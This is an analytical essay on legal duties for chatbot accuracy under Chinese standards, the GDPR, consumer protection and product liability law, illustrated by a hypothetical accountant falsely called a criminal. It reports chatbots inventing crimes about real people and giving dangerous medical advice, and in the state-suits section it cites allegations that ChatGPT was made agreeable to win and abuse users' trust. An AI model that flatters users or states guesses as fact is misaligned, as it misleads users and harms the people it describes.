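In the first test, an answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed security risks. Seventeen of these concern either violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion, or discrimination. Others concern commercial wrongdoing, such as disclosing trade secrets, and violations of people's rights, such as privacy. The 90% therefore mainly measures compliance with content rules, and a chatbot could pass while getting many ordinary dates and figures wrong.

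Only one of the 31 risks is inaccuracy itself. It applies to services with high security needs, such as medical information, and covers content that seriously conflicts with scientific common sense or mainstream understanding. A related risk is content that has no serious errors but is too unreliable to help the user. False statements can also fall under other headings, such as harmful false information or damage to someone's reputation.

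The question bank must have at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the others. A provider could therefore devote 20 of 2,000 questions, or 1%, to inaccuracy. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of these questions. If the chatbot got all ten wrong, its pass rate would fall by one percentage point, and it could fail another 90 questions and still pass. A false claim about Anna Berg's conviction would count as damage to her reputation, but it would affect the result only if the test included a question about her, and then as one failure in 1,000.

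The refusal tests are a good idea because a provider cannot pass them by making its chatbot decline every difficult question. A chatbot that refused everything would pass the second test and fail the third. But the questions it should answer concern subjects such as Chinese history, culture, gender and health, so the 5% limit doesn't measure whether it abstains when it lacks the relevant facts.

The Chinese standard shows that a regulator can write numerical tests for a general-purpose chatbot. This is possible largely because the standard defines the content to be prevented. To write a comparable test of factual accuracy, a regulator would have to decide which facts matter and how much each error counts.

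### Fixed thresholds or rules of procedure

*AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) offers the EU specifications for diagnostic tests for conditions such as HIV as an example of a precise standard. They set the number of experiments, the metrics to record, who should administer the test, and the thresholds the test must exceed. A manufacturer knows in advance whether its product will pass, and a regulator can reject one that doesn't. Under a purely procedural standard, by contrast, a provider can set itself an easy target, document every step, and still sell a poor product.

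The comparison has limits because an HIV test has one purpose and two possible results, and laboratories can establish who has the virus. A hiring tool that extracts degrees from CVs is similar, but a chatbot that answers any question is not. According to the AI Standards Hub, a British catalogue of standards, an international specification on AI quality leaves out exact metrics and thresholds because they vary with the system. Standards could still set separate numbers for common, narrow uses.

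A threshold can also reward developers for training on the test questions if those questions are public. If each provider writes its own questions, as in China, a 90% pass rate may be harder to reach at one company than at another. Regulators could reduce both problems by keeping a private question bank and replacing it regularly, but they would need money and expertise, and someone would have to set a new pass mark whenever the questions became easier or harder.

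Pouget and Zuhdi also report that standards writers at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set thresholds for risks to fundamental rights because they felt they lacked the expertise and authority. Consumer and civil society groups agreed that such decisions belong in the democratic process. How many qualified applicants a hiring tool may wrongly reject is partly a question about fairness, which engineers have no special authority to answer. But this objection is to standards bodies setting thresholds, and the Commission could set them instead, since the Act allows it to adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, in certain cases.

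A number can also trigger further investigation instead of serving as a pass mark. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that a 20% difference in a hiring tool's scores between protected groups, such as men and women, could do so. The Commission could set a similar trigger for accuracy. If a tool misread more than 5% of qualifications, for example, the provider would have to explain why and show what it had done about it. Providers with unusual but legitimate products could still make their case, and a regulator would no longer have to rely on the word "appropriate" alone.

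Standards could also set how much testing a product needs. The electronic safety standard IEC 61508 has four levels and requires precautions based on the harm a failure could cause. An accuracy standard could similarly require a few hundred graded answers for a tool that sorts applications by subject, and tens of thousands for one that flags criminal convictions. CEN and CENELEC could write such a rule without deciding how many errors society should accept. The rule would stop a provider from declaring 99% accuracy for a high-stakes product after testing it on only 100 questions.

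## Data protection law: accuracy of statements about a person

A screening tool that is right about 98.9% of applicants can comply with the AI Act and still wrongly label an applicant a criminal. Data protection law addresses such individual errors. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, whether or not the system that produces it is high-risk under the AI Act. It therefore already applies to general-purpose chatbots when they make statements about people.

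### What the GDPR requires

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". The controller, the company that decides why and how to use the data, must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. It must also be able to show that it complies. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

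Article 16 also entitles people to have inaccurate data about them corrected, and Article 17 entitles them to have data erased on certain grounds, such as unlawful use, with exceptions that include freedom of expression. The company must respond without undue delay and within a month, although it can take two more months for complex requests.

Whether personal data are accurate depends on what they are used for. The EU Court of Justice explained this in *Nowak* (2017), a case under the GDPR's predecessor. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked for his exam script. The court held that his answers were personal data, but that wrong answers did not make the data inaccurate, because the script's purpose was to record what he knew on the day. The data would have been inaccurate if the examiners had mixed up his pages with another candidate's.

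A chatbot company might use this reasoning to defend hallucinations, but the defence is weak for a product that people use to look things up. OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the federal privacy regulator, that its general purpose in using personal information was to build models that produce relevant text by predicting the next word. If that is the purpose, a plausible falsehood serves it as well as a fact. But unlike Nowak's wrong answers, which were a true record of his exam, an invented conviction is not a true record of anything. The defence is much stronger if the user asked for a short story. Jansen makes a similar distinction in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, arguing that whether a hallucination is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional.

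The UK data protection regulator's guidance on AI separates this legal duty from "statistical accuracy", which is how often a system's outputs are right. A system does not have to be 100% statistically accurate to comply, but a person it gets wrong can still demand a correction. The guidance also advises companies to record inferences as inferences. A bank's note that a customer "may default" is not false just because she later pays. Chatbots often state guesses as facts, so those guesses lack this protection.

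### Whether the model itself contains personal data

European regulators agree that a chatbot's output can be personal data, but they have disagreed about whether the model itself contains any. The discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), from the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, argued that language models store only mathematical relationships between fragments of text, not personal data. On this view, storing a model is not "processing" under the GDPR. People can still ask for the correction or deletion of a system's inputs and outputs, as Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation* notes.

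The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, took a different view five months later. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data from the training text may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A company can treat its model as anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone obtaining such data from it, through a deliberate attack or an ordinary question, is insignificant. Regulators have to decide this case by case. The opinion adds that any data obtained may be inaccurate, because the model infers them statistically.

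The Board's argument is stronger for facts that a model has memorised. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), points out that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. A model can contain a birthday that nobody can find by reading its parameters, just as an encrypted file can contain one that nobody can read without decrypting it. The Hamburg view is more persuasive for invented facts. If Berg's name appeared once in the training data and the model fills in the rest from general patterns in stories about accountants, her "conviction" may not exist anywhere until the model generates it.

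The dispute affects what she can ask for. The company only has to deal with its chatbot's answers if the model contains no personal data, but if it contains data about her, the accuracy principle also applies to the model. The Board did not explain how a company would correct the model, because the Irish authority, which requested the opinion, had not asked about accuracy.

### Whether a warning is enough

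Chatbot companies tell users that answers may contain mistakes. In May 2024, a task force of the European Data Protection Board published preliminary views on ChatGPT. It considered such notices useful for transparency but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle" (quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*). According to DailyAI, the task force reasoned that users are likely to take the output as factually accurate, including what it states about individuals.

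Canadian regulators gave a larger role to warnings about accuracy. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) summarises an inquiry into GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the office ran with three provincial regulators. Canada's federal law requires personal information to be as accurate as necessary for its purpose, and the regulators considered users' purposes. Someone writing a wedding speech needs less accuracy than someone assessing a job applicant. The regulators concluded that users must know how accurate the answers are to judge whether they are good enough.

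OpenAI failed this test. Its warning appeared in small grey type below the box where users enter questions, away from the answers. The company had also never measured how accurate these models were about people. When the regulators asked for figures, it cited an outside study that put ChatGPT's hallucination rate at 3%. That study measured how faithful summaries were to supplied documents, and the regulators gave it little weight.

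OpenAI later supplied results from PersonQA, a set of questions about people with publicly available answers. Without web search, the models tested answered between 15.5% and 70% of the questions correctly, averaging 41%. The other 59% may include abstentions as well as false answers. For GPT-5 with extended reasoning, OpenAI reported hallucination rates in biographies of 1.0% with web search and 3.7% without. But those tests covered notable people, so they provide little evidence about errors concerning private individuals.

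The federal office considered the accuracy complaint well founded but conditionally resolved, given OpenAI's new measures and commitments. Quebec's regulator made no finding on accuracy, because its law requires information to be accurate only when a company uses it to make a decision about the person.

The Canadian approach protects users better than it protects the people they ask about. A prominent warning may stop one of Berg's clients from relying on the chatbot, but it leaves the accusation uncorrected, and the client may still hire someone else as a precaution. The task force's answer fits the GDPR better because that law gives the right to accuracy to the person the data describe.

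### Correcting one fact

In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because it was not possible to correct the data.

A bank can correct a customer's birthday by changing one field in a database, but a language model has no such field, because training adjusts billions of parameters together and each of them contributes to answers on many subjects. The training text is also hard to search. The *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) from Ireland's Data Protection Commission describes a complaint that began in the Netherlands, in which a person asked OpenAI for all the personal data it had used in training. OpenAI told the person that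 it had no index of people. It could search for an email address, and found no match, but such a search would not reveal every mention of the person. It offered to filter the person's verified data out of future training, and the Irish authority treated the complaint as settled.

OpenAI described further measures to the Canadian regulators. Each acts at a different point and leaves a different gap.

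| Measure | What it changes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | What future models learn | The current model stays the same, and a future one may invent the claim anyway |
| Fine-tuning | The model's parameters | The claim may return when a user words the question differently |
| Searching the web when someone asks about the person | The text on which the model bases its answer | The search may find a wrong source or another person with that name |
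| Blocking the name | Whether the chatbot answers at all | Users lose true information, including about namesakes |
| Blocking one detail about a public figure | Whether that detail appears | The filter may miss a paraphrase |

Before OpenAI corrects or blocks a statement, it has to verify that the information is about the person who complains. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada saw a gap in this process because people with common names may be unable to prove that it is, and OpenAI would then neither correct nor block the statement. But the Office accepted that guaranteeing a statement will not recur may be "almost impossible", and that blocking may sometimes be the only alternative to correction.

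Researchers have tried to change single facts inside models, with mixed results. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2025) tested methods that alter selected parameters to replace one answer with another. Earlier studies had reported success rates of about 97%, but their tests fed the model parts of the correct answer as it responded. Without this help, the rate fell to 38.5%.

Removing a fact is also difficult. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger applied methods meant to make models forget a set of facts, chosen so that none could be inferred from the others. They then retrained the models on some of those facts and tested them on the rest. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the information had remained in their weights. Ordinary users cannot retrain a commercial chatbot, but its developer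 does so regularly, and a later update could bring back a supposedly forgotten fact.

These experiments concern facts that models had learned. If a model invented a conviction, there may be no learned fact to remove. The developer would have to teach the model something new, such as that Berg has no convictions or that it should not answer questions about her record. Even a true correction has a drawback, because an unprompted statement that "Anna Berg has never been convicted of fraud" may make readers wonder why the chatbot mentioned it.

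### What regulators and courts have done

The most serious known complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT who he was. The response was that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence (Fortune, 2025). None of this was true, but Jansen notes that the response also contained details resembling his real life. Those details made him easier to identify and probably made the story more believable.

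noyb (2025) argued in a complaint to Norway's data protection authority that the answer violated Article 5(1)(d), and asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, ChatGPT apparently stopped repeating the false story once it began searching the web for people's names, but Holmen and noyb remain concerned that the model may have retained it. If web search has fixed the answer, a regulator will have to decide whether that is enough. The Hamburg view suggests that it is. Under the Board's opinion, the regulator would first have to check whether anyone could still obtain the story from the model.

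No regulator has decided either complaint, as far as the public record shows. The GDPR gives the main role in cross-border cases to the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment, which for OpenAI is Ireland. The birthday complaint reached a complaint-handling unit of Ireland's Data Protection Commission in January 2025, and noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending late that year. The Holmen complaint also moved to Ireland in 2025 and was still there in October 2026. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a review of its AI supervision from 2021 to 2025, has sections on transparency, children and several other subjects but none on accuracy. The authority may discuss accuracy elsewhere, but it apparently has not made accuracy a priority.

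Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, went further but lost in court on jurisdiction. It temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023 and fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision of November 2024. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* gives the main grounds as training on personal data without an adequate legal basis and a lack of transparency. The Garante also objected to an unreported data breach and missing age checks. It did not base the fine on false statements about people, so a win in court might have settled little about accuracy obligations.

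On 18 March 2026, a court in Rome annulled the fine. According to PPC Land, the court held that the Garante should have transferred the case in February 2024, when the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European establishment. The Garante issued its decision nine months later. The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind in Europe.

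In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that would make it easier for developers to justify training AI on personal data. The amendments would not change the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d).

### Checking a correction

A regulator can check a statement about one person far more easily than an error rate. Berg can show a certificate from the criminal records office, whereas measuring an error rate means choosing a benchmark and grading thousands of answers. It is much harder to show that the chatbot will not repeat the claim.

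Suppose the company fine-tunes its model and then asks about Berg 300 times without seeing the accusation. Under the 3/*n* rule, the chatbot could still repeat it in up to about 1% of answers. At that rate, if 50 clients ask about her in a year, the chance that at least one sees the accusation is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. With 3,000 answers free of the accusation, the upper limit on the rate falls to 0.1% and the chance to about 5%. Both figures apply only if clients word their questions much as the company did, and only until the model is next changed.

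A filter is easier to verify because it works outside the model. The company can test whether it catches each spelling of her name and get the same result each time. The filter will still miss an answer that identifies her as "the accountant who runs the office on Mill Street". But Article 5(1)(d) requires every reasonable step, not a guarantee. A company that blocks the claim, tests several wordings and repeats the tests after each update has a good case that it has complied, even if the claim appears once more.

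### Anna Berg under data protection law

The claim that a court convicted Berg is false information about an identifiable person, so it is inaccurate personal data from the first time the chatbot generates it. The company's low error rate does not change this, and in the task force's view, neither does its on-screen warning. It is uncertain whether the company broke the law before day 10. It did not know about this error, but it knew that language models invent facts about obscure people. One reasonable precaution would have been to stop the chatbot from alleging crimes unless it had found a source. If the company took no such precautions, a regulator could find a breach even without a complaint from Berg.

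Once she notifies the company on day 10, it also has a duty to respond. It may need to confirm who she is, particularly if there are several accountants called Anna Berg. She can ask it to restrict its use of the data while it checks. The second answer, on day 20, falls within the one-month limit for a reply, so it does not by itself prove that the company was late. But the company must act without undue delay, and adding a name to a blocklist takes far less than ten days. If it had confirmed her identity on day 11 and then done nothing, it would struggle to justify the second answer.

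If a company's language model produces a false accusation against an accountant, the company could block her name. That would stop the accusation, but it would also hide her qualifications from potential clients. She could argue that Article 16 of the GDPR entitles her to a correct answer, not just the removal of the false one. The company would reply that it cannot guarantee a correct answer, and no European decision has yet settled the question.

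Article 19 of the GDPR could help her reach people who have already read the claim. It requires a company that corrects or erases personal data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the users who asked about her on day 1 and day 20 were logged in, the company may be able to find their conversations and tell these users that the conviction was invented. She can also seek compensation under the GDPR for harm caused by a violation of its rules, separately from any claim for damage to her reputation.

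## Consumer protection: accuracy claims a company must be able to support

While data protection law protects the people a chatbot describes, consumer protection law protects those who use or buy it, mainly by holding the company to its claims about the product. A company can generally sell a chatbot that gets 30% of its answers wrong, as long as it does not lead customers to expect better. If it advertises an error rate of 2%, it needs evidence for that figure before publishing the advertisement.

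### Deception and substantiation

The FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in US commerce, and the states have similar laws. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a company's claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or how they use the product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money.

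An accuracy claim can be implied. The FTC considers the overall impression an advertisement gives, so a video of a chatbot correctly interpreting a blood test may imply that it can do so reliably. A correction in small print often fails to remove that impression.

Companies must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim when they make it. Under this substantiation rule, an advertiser that guesses an accuracy figure breaks the law even if the figure turns out to be right. The amount of evidence required depends on factors such as the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. Accuracy claims about a tool that summarises medical records therefore need stronger evidence than claims about one that suggests recipes. If an advertisement mentions a specific kind of proof, such as laboratory tests, the company must have that proof.

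Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, authorities can similarly require a trader to prove a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is inadequate.

### Workado: a true figure for the wrong kind of text

Workado sold a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a text. The company claimed on its website that the tool was 98.3% accurate, including on text from ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. In its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), the FTC alleged that this claim was false or unsubstantiated.

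Students in Norway, not Workado, built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT, and put it online with their test results. Workado advertised their result for academic text, although it promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing and ran no tests of its own on that kind of text.

| Figure | What it measures |
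|---|---|
| 98.3% | Share of academic texts the model classified correctly |
| 74.5% | Share of non-academic texts, by people and AI, that it classified correctly in its best result |
| 53.2% | Share of AI-written non-academic texts that it recognised as AI-written |

The 53.2% figure is the model's recall, the share of AI-written texts it identified, but the FTC called it the "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content in a press release. If the 53.2% and 74.5% figures came from the same test and half the texts were AI-written, the model must have recognised about 96% of the human texts, because the average of 53.2% and 95.8% is 74.5%. Such a tool would seldom label human writing as AI-written but would miss almost half of the AI-written text. Neither figure supports the advertised 98.3%.

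Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's final order, issued in August 2025, prohibits the company from making claims about how well its detection products work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them, meaning tests or other expert evidence that qualified people have produced objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The order sets no minimum accuracy. Workado must also keep its test data, its reasons for choosing each metric, its explanation of why the data suit the product's expected uses, and a record of how it kept training data out of the tests.

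Customers may never see this evidence. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, but it refused, saying the order already required adequate proof. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had described a duty to post a statement of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such duty, so outsiders depend on the FTC to request the records.

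### Pieces Technologies: fewer than one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI tool that drafted summaries of patients' conditions and treatment. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same limit. At least four major Texas hospitals used its products.

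The Texas attorney general investigated Pieces under the state's consumer protection law, concluded that the company's hallucination figures were "likely inaccurate", and settled with it in 2024. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its hallucination rate accurately. Because the parties settled, no court tested the evidence.

Under the 3/*n* rule, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the severe error rate was below 1 in 100,000. At five minutes a summary, this would take 25,000 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work for one person. If they found one severe error, they would need to check about 470,000 summaries to support the same claim. If they noticed only half of the severe errors, they would need to check 600,000 and find none.

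Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement, so it had plenty to sample. If the true rate of severe hallucinations were 1 in 100,000, about 54 of those summaries would contain one. Checking enough summaries was the difficult part. Corrections by doctors could have helped, but a doctor who relies on a summary to save time will not catch every error.

Readers also cannot interpret the advertised rate unless the company defines a "severe" hallucination and says whether the rate is per statement or per summary. A company that counts only errors likely to injure a patient will report a much lower rate than one that counts every wrong medication. If a summary contains 50 statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements could mean an error in one of every 2,000 summaries.

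The Texas Attorney General's settlement with Pieces requires the company to clearly disclose what any metric in its marketing means and how it calculated the result (Orrick, *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement*, 2024). Pieces can instead have an auditor substantiate its claims (Kelley Drye, *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*). It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harms and misuses of its products, and must not make unsubstantiated claims about accuracy (Rangel, *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, 2024).

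These duties last five years, and Pieces paid no money. Under FindLaw's *Texas Business and Commerce Code*, such an agreement is not an admission, but a later breach by the company counts as initial evidence that it violated the law. For a hospital choosing between products, the disclosures are more useful than Workado's private records because hospital staff can judge whether the definitions and method make sense.

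### DeepSeek and the wording of warnings

A company can also mislead people by not disclosing that its product makes mistakes. Italy's competition authority, which enforces consumer law, investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek on this basis in 2025. DeepSeek told the authority that its chatbot was free and that it ran no advertising campaigns in Italy, so the case concerned the omission rather than any accuracy figure.

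DeepSeek already displayed a notice under the box where users type: "Generated by AI, for reference only". It repeated similar words in answers on sensitive subjects. The Italian Competition Authority (2025) considered this notice too generic and objected that it appeared in English even when people wrote in Italian. DeepSeek offered several changes, which the authority made binding in December 2025:

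- A permanent Italian notice under the box and on the sign-up page, telling users always to check the answers because they may contain inaccuracies
- A further notice inside answers on subjects such as medicine, law and finance
- A full Italian translation of the terms of use, including the part on hallucinations
- Work to reduce hallucinations by filtering training data, training on specialised questions and answers, and drawing on reliable external sources

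The Italian Competition Authority closed its case against DeepSeek without finding an infringement. If DeepSeek breaks its commitments, it faces a fine of €10,000 to €10 million. By April 2026, the authority had also accepted commitments on hallucination warnings from the French developer Mistral and from NOVA AI, a service that gives users access to chatbots from several other companies (Italian Competition Authority, 2026).

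The commitment to reduce hallucinations goes further than a duty to warn, but it sets no target, so DeepSeek could reduce its error rate from 20% to 19% and say it had complied. The authority accepted that nobody can yet eliminate hallucinations, and it considered the new notices sufficient even without the technical work.

The notices are clearer than the old one, but they still give users little to act on. "May contain inaccuracies" is equally true of a chatbot that gets one answer in 1,000 wrong and one that gets one in three wrong. The Canadian privacy regulators who investigated OpenAI were stricter and wanted users to know how accurate the answers were. A notice that gave error rates for medical and legal questions would help users decide which answers to check. Advice to check everything is sound, but few people will follow it because they use chatbots to save time.

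### When a customer relies on a wrong answer

Regulators bring most cases about advertising, but a customer who loses money because of one wrong answer may also have a claim. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada refused because its policy excluded applications made after the trip.

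In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a chatbot's inaccurate answer to a customer as negligent misrepresentation. To prove this claim, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the company's website, like any other page.

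Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal replied that customers had no reason to trust that page more than the chatbot, and did not have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The Air Canada decision makes a company responsible for what its chatbot tells customers, but it does not make every error a breach. The company's duty was to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, and Air Canada offered no evidence that it had done so. A bank that had graded 1,000 of its mortgage chatbot's answers, fixed the common errors and monitored complaints would have a much better defence. Air Canada also did not explain what kind of chatbot it used, so the case may not have involved a language model. The tribunal did not decide whether contract terms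 could protect a company, because Air Canada relied on terms that it never gave the tribunal. As a small-claims decision, the ruling does not bind other courts.

This reasoning is harder to apply to developers of general-purpose chatbots. Air Canada was the best source on its own fares, so customers could reasonably trust it. OpenAI has no special knowledge of a user's symptoms, and it warns that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Several newer suits still concern medical answers. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* describes one that accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence. In another, the parents of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager who died in 2025, allege that ChatGPT advised him it was safe to combine the supplement kratom with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax. If a chatbot confidently gives a user personal advice on doses,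 a court may consider the user's reliance reasonable despite a general warning.

### The state suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps to run a 2,000-acre farm, diagnose mechanical problems and manage people's health, and alleges that they do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. It also quotes Altman promoting GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".

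The complaint contrasts this marketing with examples of failure. Lawyers have submitted filings that cite court cases ChatGPT invented, and one lawyer in California had to pay $10,000. ChatGPT gave a user incorrect tax advice and assured the user that an accountant was unnecessary. Two people described nearly identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain to a chatbot, which advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

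Some of Florida's statistics are weaker than its examples. The complaint cites a finding that about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events contain errors. That figure comes from a 2025 study of four AI assistants by European broadcasters, who counted any significant problem, including poor sourcing. About 20% of answers had major accuracy problems. The complaint also asserts that AI misdiagnoses people as often as they misdiagnose themselves. In the study it cites, by Andrew Bean and colleagues, the models identified the right condition in about 95% of cases when the researchers tested them alone. People using the same models did so in about a third of cases or fewer, partly because they left out important details. This result doesn't excuse an advertisement that implies ordinary users will get reliable medical help, and it suggests that a company should test its product with real users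 before making such a claim.

Florida asked for a temporary injunction in September 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer*. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits under their own consumer protection laws. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Iowa's suit alleges ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice. The states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable in order to win users' trust and then abused that trust (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). California sued in November over allegedly deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

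OpenAI has responded that no system can be perfect and that it has built strong protections for young users. Much of the litigation concerns self-harm, violence and children's safety, so the states could win without any court ruling on factual accuracy. If a court reaches that question, it will have to decide whether the warning inside ChatGPT corrects the impression the advertisements give.

### Whether vague praise escapes the rule

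The substantiation rule covers objective claims. US law treats vague or obviously exaggerated praise as puffery, which reasonable consumers don't take as fact. A company that advertises "98% accurate" must therefore have tests to support the figure, while a competitor can call a worse product "helpful" or "amazingly smart" without testing it. This can put a company at a disadvantage for giving customers more information.

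Vague praise that stands alone is not a factual claim, but context can turn it into one. In 2000, a US appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself but became a misleading factual claim when Papa John's used it alongside comparisons of its sauce and dough with those of Pizza Hut. Similarly, the word "reliable" implies much more next to a picture of a chatbot checking whether two drugs are safe together than it does alone on a billboard. The FTC's 2026 proposal on hidden steering also relies on implied claims about what AI systems are suitable for.

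Pizza Hut still lost its case, because it had not shown that the misleading claim influenced buyers. Vague claims are therefore harder to challenge in practice. A regulator can test "98.3% accurate" against a data set, but to challenge "reliable" it may need surveys of what consumers understood and evidence that the claim mattered to them. Altman's phrase about experts falls between the two. Few people would believe that the product literally contains a team of scientists, but many might conclude that its answers are as dependable as an expert's.

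Consumer law could reduce this advantage by requiring companies to disclose an error rate whether or not they advertise one. The AI Act will do this for high-risk systems. For ordinary chatbots, regulators have mostly settled for a general warning.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU has new rules for wrong answers that cause physical injury. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, and therefore AI systems. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

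A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the company presents the product, its foreseeable uses, and whether it can keep learning after its release. Because the test is about safety, a chatbot that regularly recommends dangerous doses might be defective, but one that often gets football results wrong is not defective for that reason. Under the directive's recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, which limits the value of notices like DeepSeek's.

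Courts can also ease the claimant's burden of proof. They can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. When technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume either or both if the claimant shows they are likely. These rules matter for language models because a user may be unable to reproduce the harmful answer.

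| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property, other than the product itself | Yes, unless the owner uses the property only for professional purposes |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless the data are for professional purposes |
| Purely financial loss, such as an unnecessary fare | No |
| Violation of privacy or discrimination, without other damage | No |

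The directive may not cover wrong answers as clearly as this table suggests, because its recitals also exclude information as such from the meaning of "product". In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU Court of Justice held that bad advice in a printed Austrian newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction.

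A chatbot developer could argue that its product's answers are also mere information. The comparison is not very convincing, because the horseradish advice had nothing to do with the newspaper as a physical object, whereas generating answers is what a chatbot's software does. A dangerous answer may result directly from how the developer trained and tested the software. Until courts settle the point, it will be unclear whether the directive covers a user injured by a chatbot's medical advice.

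### Anna Berg under consumer protection and product liability law

The false claim about Anna Berg's conviction does not by itself breach consumer protection law. If the company has promised its customers nothing beyond the on-screen warning, neither the first answer nor its repetition on day 20 contradicts what the company told them.

The company's advertising could change this. If it promotes the chatbot as a way to "check any professional's background with 99% accuracy" but has tested it only on famous people, it has repeated Workado's mistake of testing on one group of cases and advertising that accuracy for another. The FTC could act on that claim even if the chatbot had never mentioned Berg. If a help page promised to remove false statements within two days of a complaint, the company would have broken that promise by day 20, and a regulator could treat the page as deceptive if such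 failures were routine.

Berg is in a weak position because she did not buy or use the product. A client who dismissed her and paid more for another accountant might try a claim like Moffatt's. The on-screen warning would make it harder for the client to show that relying on the answer was reasonable, and the company could argue that it had taken care. That argument would be weaker against a client who saw the answer on day 20, because by then the company had known about the error for ten days.

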